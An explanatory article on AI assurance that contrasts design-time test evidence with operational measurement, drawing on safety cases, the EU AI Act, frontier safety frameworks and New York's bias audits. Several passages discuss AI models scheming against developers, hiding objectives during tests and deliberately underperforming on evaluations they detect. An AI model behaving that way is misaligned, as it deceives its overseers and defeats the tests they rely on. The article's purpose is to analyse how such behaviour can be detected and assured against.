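# Modelled and measured assurance in AI governance: why claims made at design time may not hold in operation

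## What an assurance claim is, and how modelled and measured evidence differ

AI assurance is the work of establishing whether an AI system has the properties people rely on it to have, and showing others the grounds for that conclusion. A hospital wants a diagnostic model to be accurate, a city wants a screening model to treat applicants fairly, and a government may want to know that a general-purpose model will not help anyone build a weapon. To show that a model has such a property, developers usually rely on tests, simulations and reasoning about the design, all done before release. Whether the property still holds once people are using the system is a separate question, and often nobody collects the data needed to answer it.

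Assurance is older than AI and comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, where a failure can kill people and regulators want reasons to expect that a system will be safe. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes assuring a system as justifying claims about it, so that it is rational to believe them and later experience will very probably confirm them. The part about later experience is a prediction, so people can check it.

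### The parts of a claim

*Systems and software engineering* (2025), a vocabulary standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". A claim in this sense is a true-or-false statement about one unambiguously defined property. It sets limits on the property's value and on the uncertainty about that value, and it specifies the period and conditions in which those limits apply.

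An assurance claim is a statement that a system has a stated property under stated conditions, offered as grounds for relying on it. Most statements about AI products fall well short of this. For example, an invented online pharmacy might say that its medicines chatbot "gives safe dosing advice". No observation could refute that, because it doesn't specify what counts as safe, which version of the chatbot is meant or who is asking. The pharmacy could instead make a claim that could turn out false: in each month of 2027, version 3.1 of the chatbot, answering adult customers in English with the drug database connected and a pharmacist on call, gives a wrong dose in fewer than 1 in 1,000 dosing answers. An assurance claim like this has six parts.

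| Part | What it fixes | In the pharmacy's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The thing that has to be true | Correct doses in dosing answers |
| System version | The exact product, including any model inside it | Version 3.1 |
| Population | The people or cases that count | Adult customers with dosing questions |
| Operating conditions | The inputs, tools, staff and surroundings in use | English, database connected, pharmacist on call |
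| Threshold | The value, fixed in advance, at which the claim fails | 1 wrong dose in 1,000 answers |
| Period | The time over which the claim has to hold | Each month of 2027 |

ISO's definition has no separate place for the version or the population. ISO's *Systems and software engineering* (2013), an earlier edition since withdrawn, states in a note that claims usually relate to specified versions of a product. The population could count as another condition, but it deserves its own line because an average can hide a group that the system serves badly. Suppose that 5% of the pharmacy's dosing answers concern children, and that the assistant gets 1 in 100 of those wrong and 1 in 2,000 of the rest. That comes to about 98 wrong doses in 100,000 answers, just inside the threshold, so the claim holds despite the much higher error rate for children.

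A claim can follow a standard and still be poor. ISO's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), the part of the series that covers the structure of assurance arguments, includes among its examples the claim that a memory board fails less than once in a thousand years of use. Another example is only that a safety panel considers all hazards appropriately managed. The document explicitly sets no requirements for the quality of the content put into the structure.

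### Safety cases: claim, argument, evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965; car makers, hospitals and builders of high-rise housing have since adopted them. A safety case usually has three elements, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines. The claim is a true-or-false statement about a property. Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, such as a set of test results. The argument is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim.

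The argument is the easiest element to leave out, because readers who see a claim beside a good test result tend to assume the link between them. If the pharmacy's evidence is a set of test questions that the assistant answered correctly, the pharmacy still has to argue that those questions resemble what customers will ask in 2027, and that whoever marked the answers would have noticed a wrong dose.

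Google DeepMind published a real example for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerns scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend.

- **Claim:** the model is unable to cause severe harm by scheming.
- **Argument:** to do so it would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a working awareness of its own situation, and it lacks at least one of the two.
- **Evidence:** published research and threat modelling for the first half of the argument, and the model's results on test tasks for the second.

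*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on this case and found that it left much of its claim undefined. The case did not define severe harm. Elsewhere the company had described it as incidents serious enough to significantly harm humanity, and had left society to decide which harms qualify. The reviewers therefore adopted a more specific definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They could not tell whether "the model" included tools, long-term memory and guardrails, or whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few research teams or by a company of some 185,000 people. The case also did not specify what observation would make it no longer valid, although the developer has commercial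 reasons to strengthen some of the abilities that the case depends on the model lacking.

The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the narrow claim that the model does not show top human-level stealth on the tasks Google DeepMind designed, but only weakly supported the claim that matters, that it lacks such stealth in deployment. The reviewers had little contact with the company and had set out to show that the system was unsafe. They could not establish whether the company had used the case to decide on a release or had written it as research. The gaps matter less if it was research. The reviewers also praised the case as unusually explicit, which is partly why they could find so many faults in it.

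### Two kinds of support

Evidence for an assurance claim can be modelled or measured. Modelled assurance comes from design analysis, pre-release tests, simulation or assumption, while measured assurance comes from observing the claimed property in the system as people use it. A pre-release test counts as modelled, even though the tester measures something, because the test set is itself a model of use. Its results apply to customers only as far as the chosen questions represent how customers use the system.

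Operational data count as measured assurance only if they concern the property in the claim. The pharmacy may log every conversation, track response times and collect star ratings, and still have no measured support for its dosing claim, because a customer who received a wrong dose may still rate the conversation highly. It would need a pharmacist to check a sample of real answers.

The literature has no settled name for the gap between modelled and measured evidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses two terms that each cover part of it. "Distributional validity" means that the test inputs represent the inputs in deployment, and "structural generalization" means that a pass reflects a real property of the system and not just practice at passing. Barrett and colleagues use the word "transfer". Lee and colleagues list operational data and model-based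 evidence among seven families of evidence but do not name the gap between them. The 2025 ISO vocabulary does not cover it, because its scope excludes assurance for services in ongoing operation. According to the 2022 part of the same series, which addresses the gap briefly, people have to maintain an assurance case as the system, its environment or its use changes, and continued operation can supply useful evidence. Some laws require providers to collect that evidence.

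### How a claim comes apart after release

A claim with reasonable modelled support can fail in use in four ways: the inputs or the people differ from those in the tests, the tests measured something other than the property claimed, a control that the claim depends on does not work as assumed, or the system or its users change.

Test results may not hold in operation if the inputs or the people using the system are different. To estimate even a modest failure rate by testing, say 1 in 1,000, testers have to draw their cases at random from the operational profile, which is the real mix of uses in its real proportions. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that this is demanding, because the test set-up has to reproduce the actual environment and each result has to be marked correctly. Trying a system out "randomly" does not meet the standard. For example, staff at the pharmacy might write tidy questions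 about common drugs, while customers misspell the name of something they bought abroad. Recent AI models may also behave differently because they detect that they are being tested, a capacity known as evaluation awareness. Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect, and Barrett and colleagues object that Google DeepMind offered no proof that this had not happened in its tests.

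**A measure can differ from the property it stands for.** Many AI systems have no fixed ground truth to test them against. Lee and colleagues describe how developers then compare the system with an existing one that was never certified, or use a stand-in such as expert consensus. The pharmacy might count an answer as correct when it matches the package leaflet, but the leaflet's standard dose can be dangerous for a customer with kidney disease. Kaur makes a related point about harm rates, which reports often present as facts about a model. The rate also depends on how the testers tried to provoke harm, what they counted as harm, which threats they considered and how they sampled. Changing the scoring rule changes the rate even if the model stays the same.

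An assurance claim can fail because a control does not work as assumed. A control is any measure meant to prevent, catch or limit a failure, such as a filter, an alert or the pharmacist on call. Google DeepMind's case assumes that people working under ordinary company oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do it. The reviewers found no worked examples or data behind this premise, and they gave two counter-examples. In 2012, a faulty code deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. In 2024, a bad update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. Nobody hid anything in either incident. Two accidents are enough to refute a premise that ordinary oversight never lets severe harm through, though they cannot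 establish how often it does.

Evidence gathered before release may stop applying when the system changes or its users change how it behaves. Firms often build applications on another company's model, and the supplier may update that model without notice. The product then keeps its name, but the configuration that passed the tests no longer exists. Users can also change a system's behaviour. Microsoft designed Tay, a Twitter chatbot, to learn from conversation, and in less than a day hostile users had taught it to post racist messages. Feakins and colleagues think that safety cases for the most capable AI models are badly placed to cope with change, because most are made to show that a system is safe to release at one moment. In older safety engineering, the case begins with the design and continues until the system is taken out of service. For example, an airliner is fit to fly because of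 engineering decisions made throughout its development, and the fact that it did not crash in testing is a small part of the argument. They accept that AI developers also propose monitoring after release, but they object that the proposals contain little detail. A case that nobody revisits risks becoming what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that merely endorses a decision already taken.

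Separating the causes is useful in practice because they need different remedies. For example, a larger test set will not help if a pharmacist has stopped reading the alerts.

### Three controls at 90%

Modelled figures become most misleading when people multiply them. Suppose the pharmacy puts three controls between a wrong dose and the customer: a filter that compares each dose with the database, a second model that rereads the answer, and a pharmacist who approves it. In separate trials each caught 90% of wrong doses. Of 1,000 wrong doses, then, the filter lets 100 through, the second model 10 and the pharmacist 1:

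0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

This calculation assumes independence, meaning that a failure which has slipped past one control is no harder than any other for the next one to catch. That is rarely a safe assumption. The wrong doses that reach the second model are the ones the filter missed, and whatever made them hard for the filter (an unusual drug, an ambiguous question, an error in the database that all three rely on) may make them hard for everyone. If the second and third controls each catch only half of what reaches them, the filter still lets 100 through, but the second model lets through 50 and the pharmacist 25:

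0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, or 25 in 1,000.

Customers receive 25 times as many wrong doses as the pharmacy had calculated, even though every trial result was correct. Over all 1,000 cases, the second model can miss 50 of the 100 hard ones and 50 of the 900 easy ones and still catch 90%, as its trial found. The same accounting works for the pharmacist. Three separate trials at 90% are compatible with anything from no wrong doses getting through, if there is no case that all three controls miss, to 100 in 1,000, if all three miss the same cases. To narrow that range, somebody has to test the later controls on the cases that got past the earlier ones.

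Bloomfield and Rushby call the multiplication argument "simplistic". They see no feasible way to validate independence at the level that critical systems need, and no strong reason to believe in it, since some situations are hard for any component to interpret. Their example is an accident in San Francisco in which a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw them under the wheels of a Cruise self-driving taxi. Probably no one would have put that in a test set for either the main system or its backup. Layers do not justify the figure of 1 in 1,000, but Bloomfield and Rushby still favour them. Systems with diverse components are generally more reliable than single ones, and it is possible to gain modest confidence in independence, or to detect signs that it is absent.

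### What a run of clean tests establishes

Test reports often show no failures. The pharmacy puts 300 dosing questions to its assistant and finds no wrong doses. The true failure rate may still be above zero, and a short calculation gives the highest rate that is plausible given this result.

Let *p* be the true failure rate and *n* the number of independent trials. Each trial passes with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The larger *p* is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

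(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Even with 20 trials, it gives an upper limit of 15%, close to the exact value of 14%. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, credits the rule to a 1983 paper by James Hanley and urges surgeons to learn it. Eypasch applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. Zero events was compatible with a true rate of up to 4 in 1,000 or up to 12 in 100, depending on the series. Eypasch considered it premature or even irresponsible to call such an operation the method of choice on the strength of one series.

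For the pharmacy, 300 clean answers put the upper bound at 3/300, or 1%. That is ten times its threshold of 1 in 1,000, so the test cannot support the claim. About 3,000 clean answers would. With 100,000, the bound falls to 3 in 100,000, or roughly 1 in 33,000, which is well below the threshold. If customers ask a million dosing questions a year, the 300-answer bound would allow for up to 10,000 wrong doses and the 100,000-answer bound up to 30, though the true number may be far lower. Kaur applies the exact form of the same bound to red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. Ruling out a harm rate of 1% at this level of confidence takes 299 clean prompts. Existing public test sets are larger than that, but the number required for very rare harms becomes impractically large.

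The formula assumes that the trials are independent. If the 300 questions are really 10 questions in 30 wordings each, and the wordings of a question either all pass or all fail, the pharmacy has run only 10 trials, and the exact bound is about 26%. The formula also assumes that the test questions come from the same mix as the customers' questions. If they don't, 100,000 trials without a failure establish a very low failure rate on the test set, but running more of them would not establish the rate for customers.

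### Why modelled evidence is still needed

Modelled evidence is still necessary. Before release, a system has no users and no operational data. Developers can observe how often a chatbot gives real customers a wrong dose only by letting it answer them, so modelled evidence is the only kind available when deciding on the first release. Tests and simulations can also stage an emergency that might not occur in years of operation, without hurting anyone.

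Bloomfield and Rushby describe how the two kinds of evidence can be used in sequence. If all we know about a system is that it has run for *n* hours without failure, it has only about an even chance of running another *n* hours without one. But if examining the design has already made engineers 95% confident that the system has no faults, the same *n* hours without failure make it likely that another 10*n* will follow. So 10,000 hours of failure-free testing can support 100,000 hours of operation, perhaps the first year of a small fleet. That year's record can then support the next year with a larger fleet, provided the future resembles the past. Meanwhile, engineers can watch for lesser warning signs, called safety performance indicators.

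Philip Koopman, who works on the safety of self-driving cars, has criticised this scheme when it relies only on testing and accumulated experience. He accepts it when there is justified confidence beforehand, but notes that early users still face more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby agree about the early users and think the arrangement is ethical as long as the initial risk is already tolerable. The scheme therefore depends on how much confidence engineers have in the system before it enters service. In aviation, that confidence comes from a near-complete understanding of how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such understanding infeasible at present for most AI components, and they prefer to surround the AI with simpler safeguards that engineers can examine in full. A developer who has neither that understanding nor those safeguards has less basis for confidence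 at the start than an aircraft maker, and needs the operational record sooner.

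## What laws and safety frameworks require before and after release

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires both modelled and measured evidence for high-risk systems, but it specifies the modelled kind in far more detail. There are two groups of high-risk systems. The first covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. The second covers AI that serves as a safety component of a product regulated under the laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices and toys, if the product already needs an outside check before sale. Most duties fall on the provider, which develops the system or has it developed and markets it under its own name. An organisation that uses the system in its work is called a deployer.

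Suppose a software company sells a program that ranks job applicants, and a supermarket chain uses it to decide whom to interview. Annex III lists hiring as a high-risk use, so the software company is the provider of a high-risk system and the supermarket chain is a deployer. Five articles of the Act determine most of what the software company must show.

| Article | What has to be shown | By whom | When | Number set by the Act? | Live measurement required? |
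|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Consistent performance for the intended purpose | Provider | Before release | No, the provider sets its own thresholds | No, real-world trials are optional |
| 14, human oversight | People can oversee the system effectively while it is in use | Provider | Before release, through the design | No | No |
| 15, accuracy and robustness | An "appropriate" level, kept up throughout the system's life | Provider | Before release and afterwards | No, the provider declares the level | Not under this article |
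| 43, conformity assessment | The system meets the requirements above | Provider, or an outside body in some cases | Before release | No | No |
| 72, post-market monitoring | The system continues to meet them | Provider, partly with deployers' data | Throughout the system's life | No | Yes, but with no set metric, sample or frequency |

### When the duties start

None of this binds the software company yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Annex III systems. The technical standards that providers would use to comply were late, as were many national authorities, so lawmakers postponed the rules through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The main requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I.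 The law firm Cooley counts these as delays of 16 and 12 months.

The postponement covers only the part of the Act that classifies systems as high-risk and sets out the requirements and the duties of providers and deployers. That part includes Articles 9, 14 and 15. Articles 43 and 72 are elsewhere in the Act and keep the general start date of 2 August 2026. But they apply only to high-risk systems, so they have very little practical effect until the classification rules take effect.

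Systems that reach the market before the start date are exempt from the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly, and the provider may keep selling further units of the same model. For existing systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 at the latest. The software company could release its program in November 2027 and sell it unchanged for years without having to monitor it. If applicants start writing their CVs with chatbots, the company's old test results may no longer hold, but the exemption continues because the design has not changed.

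### What a provider shows before release

Article 9 comes closest to requiring a threshold. In the text published by the European Commission, providers have to test a system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. This prevents a provider from choosing the pass mark after running the tests, but the Act still lets the provider decide what the number is. The software company might decide that its ranking must agree with experienced recruiters in 80% of cases. It would then have to explain why 80% is enough and why agreement with recruiters is the right measure.

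The tests may include a trial in real-world conditions, which is as close to measured evidence as a provider can get before release. In 2026 the European Union extended this option to providers of AI for products such as medical devices, but did not make the trials mandatory. Article 9 requires risk management to continue after release and to take monitoring results into account, but the thresholds apply only to the tests.

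Accuracy is the claim that most customers care about. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a system to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout its life, and requires the provider to declare the level and the metric in the instructions for use. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The supermarket can check a declared figure. If the provider declares 80% agreement with recruiters, the supermarket can have its recruiters rank a few hundred real applications without seeing the program's ranking, then compare the two, though Article 15 does not require anyone to do this.

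The article also covers systems that keep learning after release. Providers must eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs come back as inputs. For example, a hiring program that learns from the people the supermarket hired will learn partly from its own earlier rankings. This is one way a test result can go out of date, and the Act again addresses it through design.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). According to the European Commission's text, overseers must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and remain aware of automation bias, which is the tendency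 to rely too much on a machine's output.

A provider can meet these conditions for good oversight with a clear screen layout, a manual and a warning about automation bias. Meeting them does not guarantee that the supermarket's recruiters will catch bad rankings. Researchers can measure how often reviewers catch errors in experiments, but Article 14 does not set a minimum rate or require reviewers to be tested.

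Before release, a system must undergo a conformity assessment under Article 43 to check that it meets these requirements. For most Annex III systems, including hiring tools, the provider does this alone by reviewing its own quality management and technical documentation. The European Union confirmed in 2026 that, within Annex III, outside assessors currently have a role only for biometric systems, such as remote face recognition. AI in Annex I products follows the procedure that the product law already prescribes, with the AI requirements added. If that law lets manufacturers skip the outside assessor by following official standards, they can still do so, provided the standards they follow also cover all the AI requirements.

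An outside assessor adds independence, but the evidence still comes from before release. The file includes the provider's plan for monitoring the system after release. The assessor can judge whether that plan is sensible, but no monitoring data has been collected yet.

### What a provider measures afterwards

The Act requires measured assurance in Article 72. The article, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, obliges providers to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its life. The data must allow them to evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy and human oversight. Providers therefore cannot just wait for complaints. Article 73 separately requires them to report serious incidents.

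The weak point is the supply of data. Article 72 refers to data that "may be provided by deployers" or may come from other sources. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system in line with its instructions and to inform the provider where relevant, but it does not require them to hand over a regular sample of cases with known outcomes. In the hiring example, the supermarket knows which applicants it interviewed and how the people it hired performed, but the software company finds out only if the supermarket tells it. Nobody learns how the rejected applicants would have performed, so even a supermarket that shares everything can supply only part of the data needed to measure accuracy.

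The European Commission's *Recital 155*, part of the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, presents monitoring as the way for providers to learn from experience and correct problems in good time, but it exempts the sensitive operational data of law enforcement agencies. Although there are obvious reasons for this exemption, it means that some of the systems with the gravest consequences for individuals may have the least evidence of how they perform in use.

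Until 2026, the Act also required the European Commission to issue a binding template for monitoring plans, listing what each plan had to contain. The European Union replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III rules start. The stated reason is to let providers fit monitoring to their own organisation. This flexibility has some value, since a useful measure for a hiring tool would be useless for a heart monitor. But a binding list could have required every provider to measure in operation the metric it had declared under Article 15. Without that requirement, a provider may monitor something easier.

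### Four frameworks, phase by phase

The imbalance between the two kinds of evidence also appears outside the EU. *Beyond the Questionnaire* (2026), a preprint posted in June, compares four documents that British government departments regularly encounter: the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the EU AI Act and the UK government's AI Playbook. Only the Act is binding law. The preprint's sole author divided the life of an AI system into four phases and graded how fully each document covers each phase. "Dense" means that the document names an activity and gives some idea of how to carry it out. "Partial" means that it only names the activity, and "implicit" means that a reader has to infer it. The author did not use the fourth grade, "absent", for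 any phase.

| Phase | NIST | OECD | EU AI Act | UK Playbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | Dense | Partial | Dense | Dense |
| Activation | Implicit | Implicit | Partial | Implicit |
| Operation | Partial | Partial | Dense | Dense |
| Learning from operation | Implicit | Implicit | Partial | Partial |

"Activation" is the handover into live service, when an organisation records what normal operation looks like. In the preprint's example, a department uses AI to route incoming letters to the right staff. In the first weeks, the department would record what kinds of letters arrive, how often the system routes them correctly, how long they take to reach someone, and whether different groups of people wait equally long. It would then set the limits that trigger an alert. A department that skips this step can still monitor the system, but if routing accuracy is 88% a year later,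 it will not know whether accuracy has fallen.

The low grades for activation are therefore the most interesting result for anyone comparing a claim with operational data. The EU gets "partial" only because the monitoring plan must be in the technical file before release, which arguably forces the provider to think about a baseline. The preprint still relies on the EU's binding template to supply detail, because it appeared a month before the EU gave that template up.

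The low grades for learning deserve more caution because they depend partly on the author's definition of this phase, which is passing lessons from one organisation to another, for instance between government departments. A document that tells a company to learn from its own incidents gets little credit under that definition.

One person, a doctoral researcher at the University of Portsmouth, did all the grading. The researcher also runs a company that builds tools for the activation and operation phases, and so has a commercial reason to find activation neglected. The preprint discloses both facts, cites the articles or principles behind each of its 16 grades and invites a second coder to repeat the exercise. About six discussions with British officials helped to refine the scheme but did not test the grades. A second coder would probably find the same large contrast between the first two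 rows, but whether a given cell should be "partial" or "implicit" is much less certain. The grades describe texts, so they do not show how many organisations record a baseline when no document requires it.

### What AI developers commit themselves to

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models write much of the detail themselves, in frontier safety frameworks. A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will identify and limit catastrophic risks from its models, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. These policies began as voluntary promises and now have some legal weight. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. In the EU, developers can show that they comply with their duties for the riskiest general-purpose models by signing a code of practice that requires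 such a framework.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On each criterion, a framework could score from 0% (not mentioned) to 100% (meets the highest standard). Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, which suggests that the low scores are not simply due to an impossible standard.

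Developers scored lower on what the study calls assurance processes than on any other measure for treating risk. These processes produce positive evidence that a model is safe even if security measures and misuse filters are not enough. They matter mainly for the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions. OpenAI scored 30%, the other 11 developers scored between 0% and 22%, and the median was 6%. OpenAI's framework lists outcomes that would count as safe, such as a model being unable to carry out tasks autonomously. Stelling and colleagues regard these as goals for behaviour that lack a measurable threshold for when a model has met them.

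They also scored whether each framework states the assumptions its assurance depends on. Ten of the 12 companies got 10% or less. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%, because its framework states that assurance relies on assumptions, such as what a model is inclined to do, but does not specify which assumptions apply to which process. Similarly, outside reviewers found that the company's scheming safety case relies on an important premise about ordinary company oversight. The safety case states this premise openly, which most competitors have not done, but gives no data to support it.

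Nobody can monitor an assumption that a framework leaves unstated. If a framework stated that its safeguards work as long as fewer than 1% of bypass attempts succeed, staff could count bypasses after release and see when the assumption failed. No framework in the study set such a measurable limit for safeguards against misuse. Nine of the 12 companies also scored 10% or less on monitoring for new kinds of risk after deployment.

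The scores measure what companies have promised in one type of document. A company may do much more in private, or less than it promised. For example, xAI released its model Grok 4 without the report on test results that its framework had led readers to expect. Companies also received credit for having a process, whether or not the process was any good. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, which helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third. They scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. The scores are therefore better evidence of what an outsider could have held these companies to in 2025 than of how safe the companies were.

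### Can behavioural tests show that something is absent?

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) raise a more basic objection in their May position paper, *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. They argue that the usual tests cannot verify some safety claims, however carefully developers write their frameworks. Their main example is a hidden objective, a goal that a model pursues but does not reveal. Testers give the model tasks and look at what it does. If a model with a hidden objective behaves well whenever it might be under test, its results will be identical to those of a model without one, and more tests of the same kind will not tell them apart.

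The paper builds two definitions on this argument. A safety claim is "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. The "audit gap" concerns access. Seth and Sankarapu rank the access an evaluator might have on a five-step scale:

1. behavioural, where the evaluator sees only outputs
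2. outside-the-box, which adds documentation
3. grey-box, which adds some access to the model's internals
4. white-box, which gives full access to them
5. state-embedded, the highest level

For each law or policy *i*, *A*ᵢ is the level that its accepted evidence implicitly assumes, and *V*ᵢ is the highest level that independent evaluators can routinely get. The audit gap is the difference between the two when *V*ᵢ is lower than *A*ᵢ.

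The paper examines seven laws and policies and finds that each has such a gap for at least one of its claims. Singapore's testing scheme, AI Verify, does best, because much of what it covers is suited to behavioural testing. California's SB-53 does worst. It kept the concern with catastrophic risk from an earlier Californian bill, which the governor had vetoed, but dropped that bill's requirement for outside safety determinations.

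Deciding on *A*ᵢ takes a good deal of interpretation. Few of these texts explicitly require proof that a model has no hidden objectives, and the two researchers accept that a company may satisfy the law by documenting its tests. The gap is therefore between what evaluators can check and what the researchers think a law presupposes. For example, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that overseers can correctly interpret a system's output, but it doesn't define how faithful an explanation has to be, so a coloured map of the words that influenced an answer might be enough. The researchers prefer a stricter reading, under which such a map establishes very little.

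The best reply to the central argument is that a clean test record is worthless only if concealment is perfect. Let *p* be the probability, before testing, that a model has a hidden objective, and let *h* be the probability that a model with one gets through all the tests undetected. Assume that a model without one always passes. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a model has a hidden objective after it has passed is

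*ph* / (*ph* + 1 − *p*).

If *p* is 10% and concealment never fails, *h* is 1 and the probability of a hidden objective stays at 10%, so the tests provide no information, as the paper argues. If the tests would have exposed half of the models with hidden objectives, the probability falls to about 5%. If they would have exposed nine in ten, it falls to about 1%. Behavioural tests can therefore lower the probability of a hidden objective but not bring it to zero, and the size of the reduction depends on *h*.

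Researchers can learn something about *h* by training a model to have a hidden objective and seeing whether auditors who don't know what it is can find it. Seth and Sankarapu cite a blind exercise of this kind, in which teams with tools for examining a model's internals did better than a team without access to the data. They take this as support for interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model. But the teams differed in access as well as in tools, so the exercise does not isolate what the tools contributed. A planted objective may also be easier to find than one that arises by accident in training, in which case the exercise would underestimate *h*.

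The paper proposes that developers let outside evaluators supplement behavioural tests with evidence from inside the model. One method is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity and looks for a pattern associated with, for example, deception. In one study the paper cites, such probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while flagging 1% of honest ones. If 100 responses in 100,000 are deceptive, the probe catches at least 95 of them but also flags 999 honest responses, so about ten in every eleven alarms are false. A probe also has to learn from known examples of deception, and an unknown hidden objective may not look the same. The paper concedes that interpretability is not yet mature enough to close the gap alone, and that behavioural tests are often adequate for more ordinary claims about bias, robustness or narrow capabilities.

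Both researchers work at Lexsi Labs, a company lab that develops interpretability methods, so rules calling for this kind of evidence could benefit their employer. The claim that probes are the right remedy therefore deserves more scrutiny, though the logical point about perfect concealment does not depend on who makes it.

### New York's bias audits

Tests can measure bias in hiring, and there is some evidence of how a legal requirement to test for it has worked. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, forbids employers to use an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the audit online and tell candidates about the tool.

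The audit is mostly arithmetic. For a tool that accepts or rejects people, the auditor works out the selection rate of each group, which is the share of its applicants that the tool selects, and divides it by the rate of the group with the highest one. The result is the impact ratio. If the supermarket's program puts forward 200 of 800 men and 90 of 600 women, the selection rates are 25% and 15%, and the impact ratio for women is

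0.15 / 0.25 = 0.6.

For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The audit does not cover age or disability. It also does not measure accuracy, so the supermarket cannot learn from it whether the people the tool prefers are better at the job.

Local Law 144 goes further than most laws by normally requiring auditors to use historical data, meaning data from the tool's real use. They may use test data only when there is not enough historical data. A New York audit can therefore be measured assurance in the full sense. However, several employers may pool their data, and the pooled ratio may not match the ratio at any one of them. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so the supermarket could publish its 0.6 and keep using the tool under Local Law 144. Other discrimination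 law would still apply, and American regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the audit reports and candidate notices that the law requires. They found 18 reports and 13 notices. These counts do not show how many employers comply, because the law covers only some tools and employers decide for themselves whether theirs qualify. A tool is covered only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion, which the city's rules define narrowly. For example, a tool is covered if the employer relies on its score alone or gives the score more weight than any other criterion. An employer with no posted audit may have no such tool, may have one that it considers outside the law, or may be breaking the law. An outsider cannot tell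 which from the website, and the study's title refers to this uncertainty.

The city can ask questions that students cannot, but it has seldom done so. The Office of the New York State Comptroller examined enforcement in an audit published in December 2025. The responsible city department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. Few complaints are to be expected, since a rejected applicant who never received a notice has no reason to suspect that a tool was involved. The department had also reviewed 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. These cases are only potential because state auditors, like students, cannot tell what a missing audit means until somebody establishes how the company uses its tool. Still, the difference between one and 17 shows that the department's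 low count was poor evidence of compliance.

### Why rules lean on evidence from before release

Regulators understandably rely on design-time evidence, because no other kind exists yet when someone has to decide whether a new product may go on sale.

Documents are also quick to inspect, and an official can read a monitoring plan in an afternoon. Measuring a rare failure takes much longer. By the rule of three, supporting a claim of fewer than 1 error in 1,000 requires checking about 3,000 cases and finding no errors. At five minutes a case, that takes 250 hours of expert time, and if the claim has to hold every month, the check must be repeated every month. Authorities that were not ready to supervise the Act's paperwork in 2026 are unlikely to have that much expert time available.

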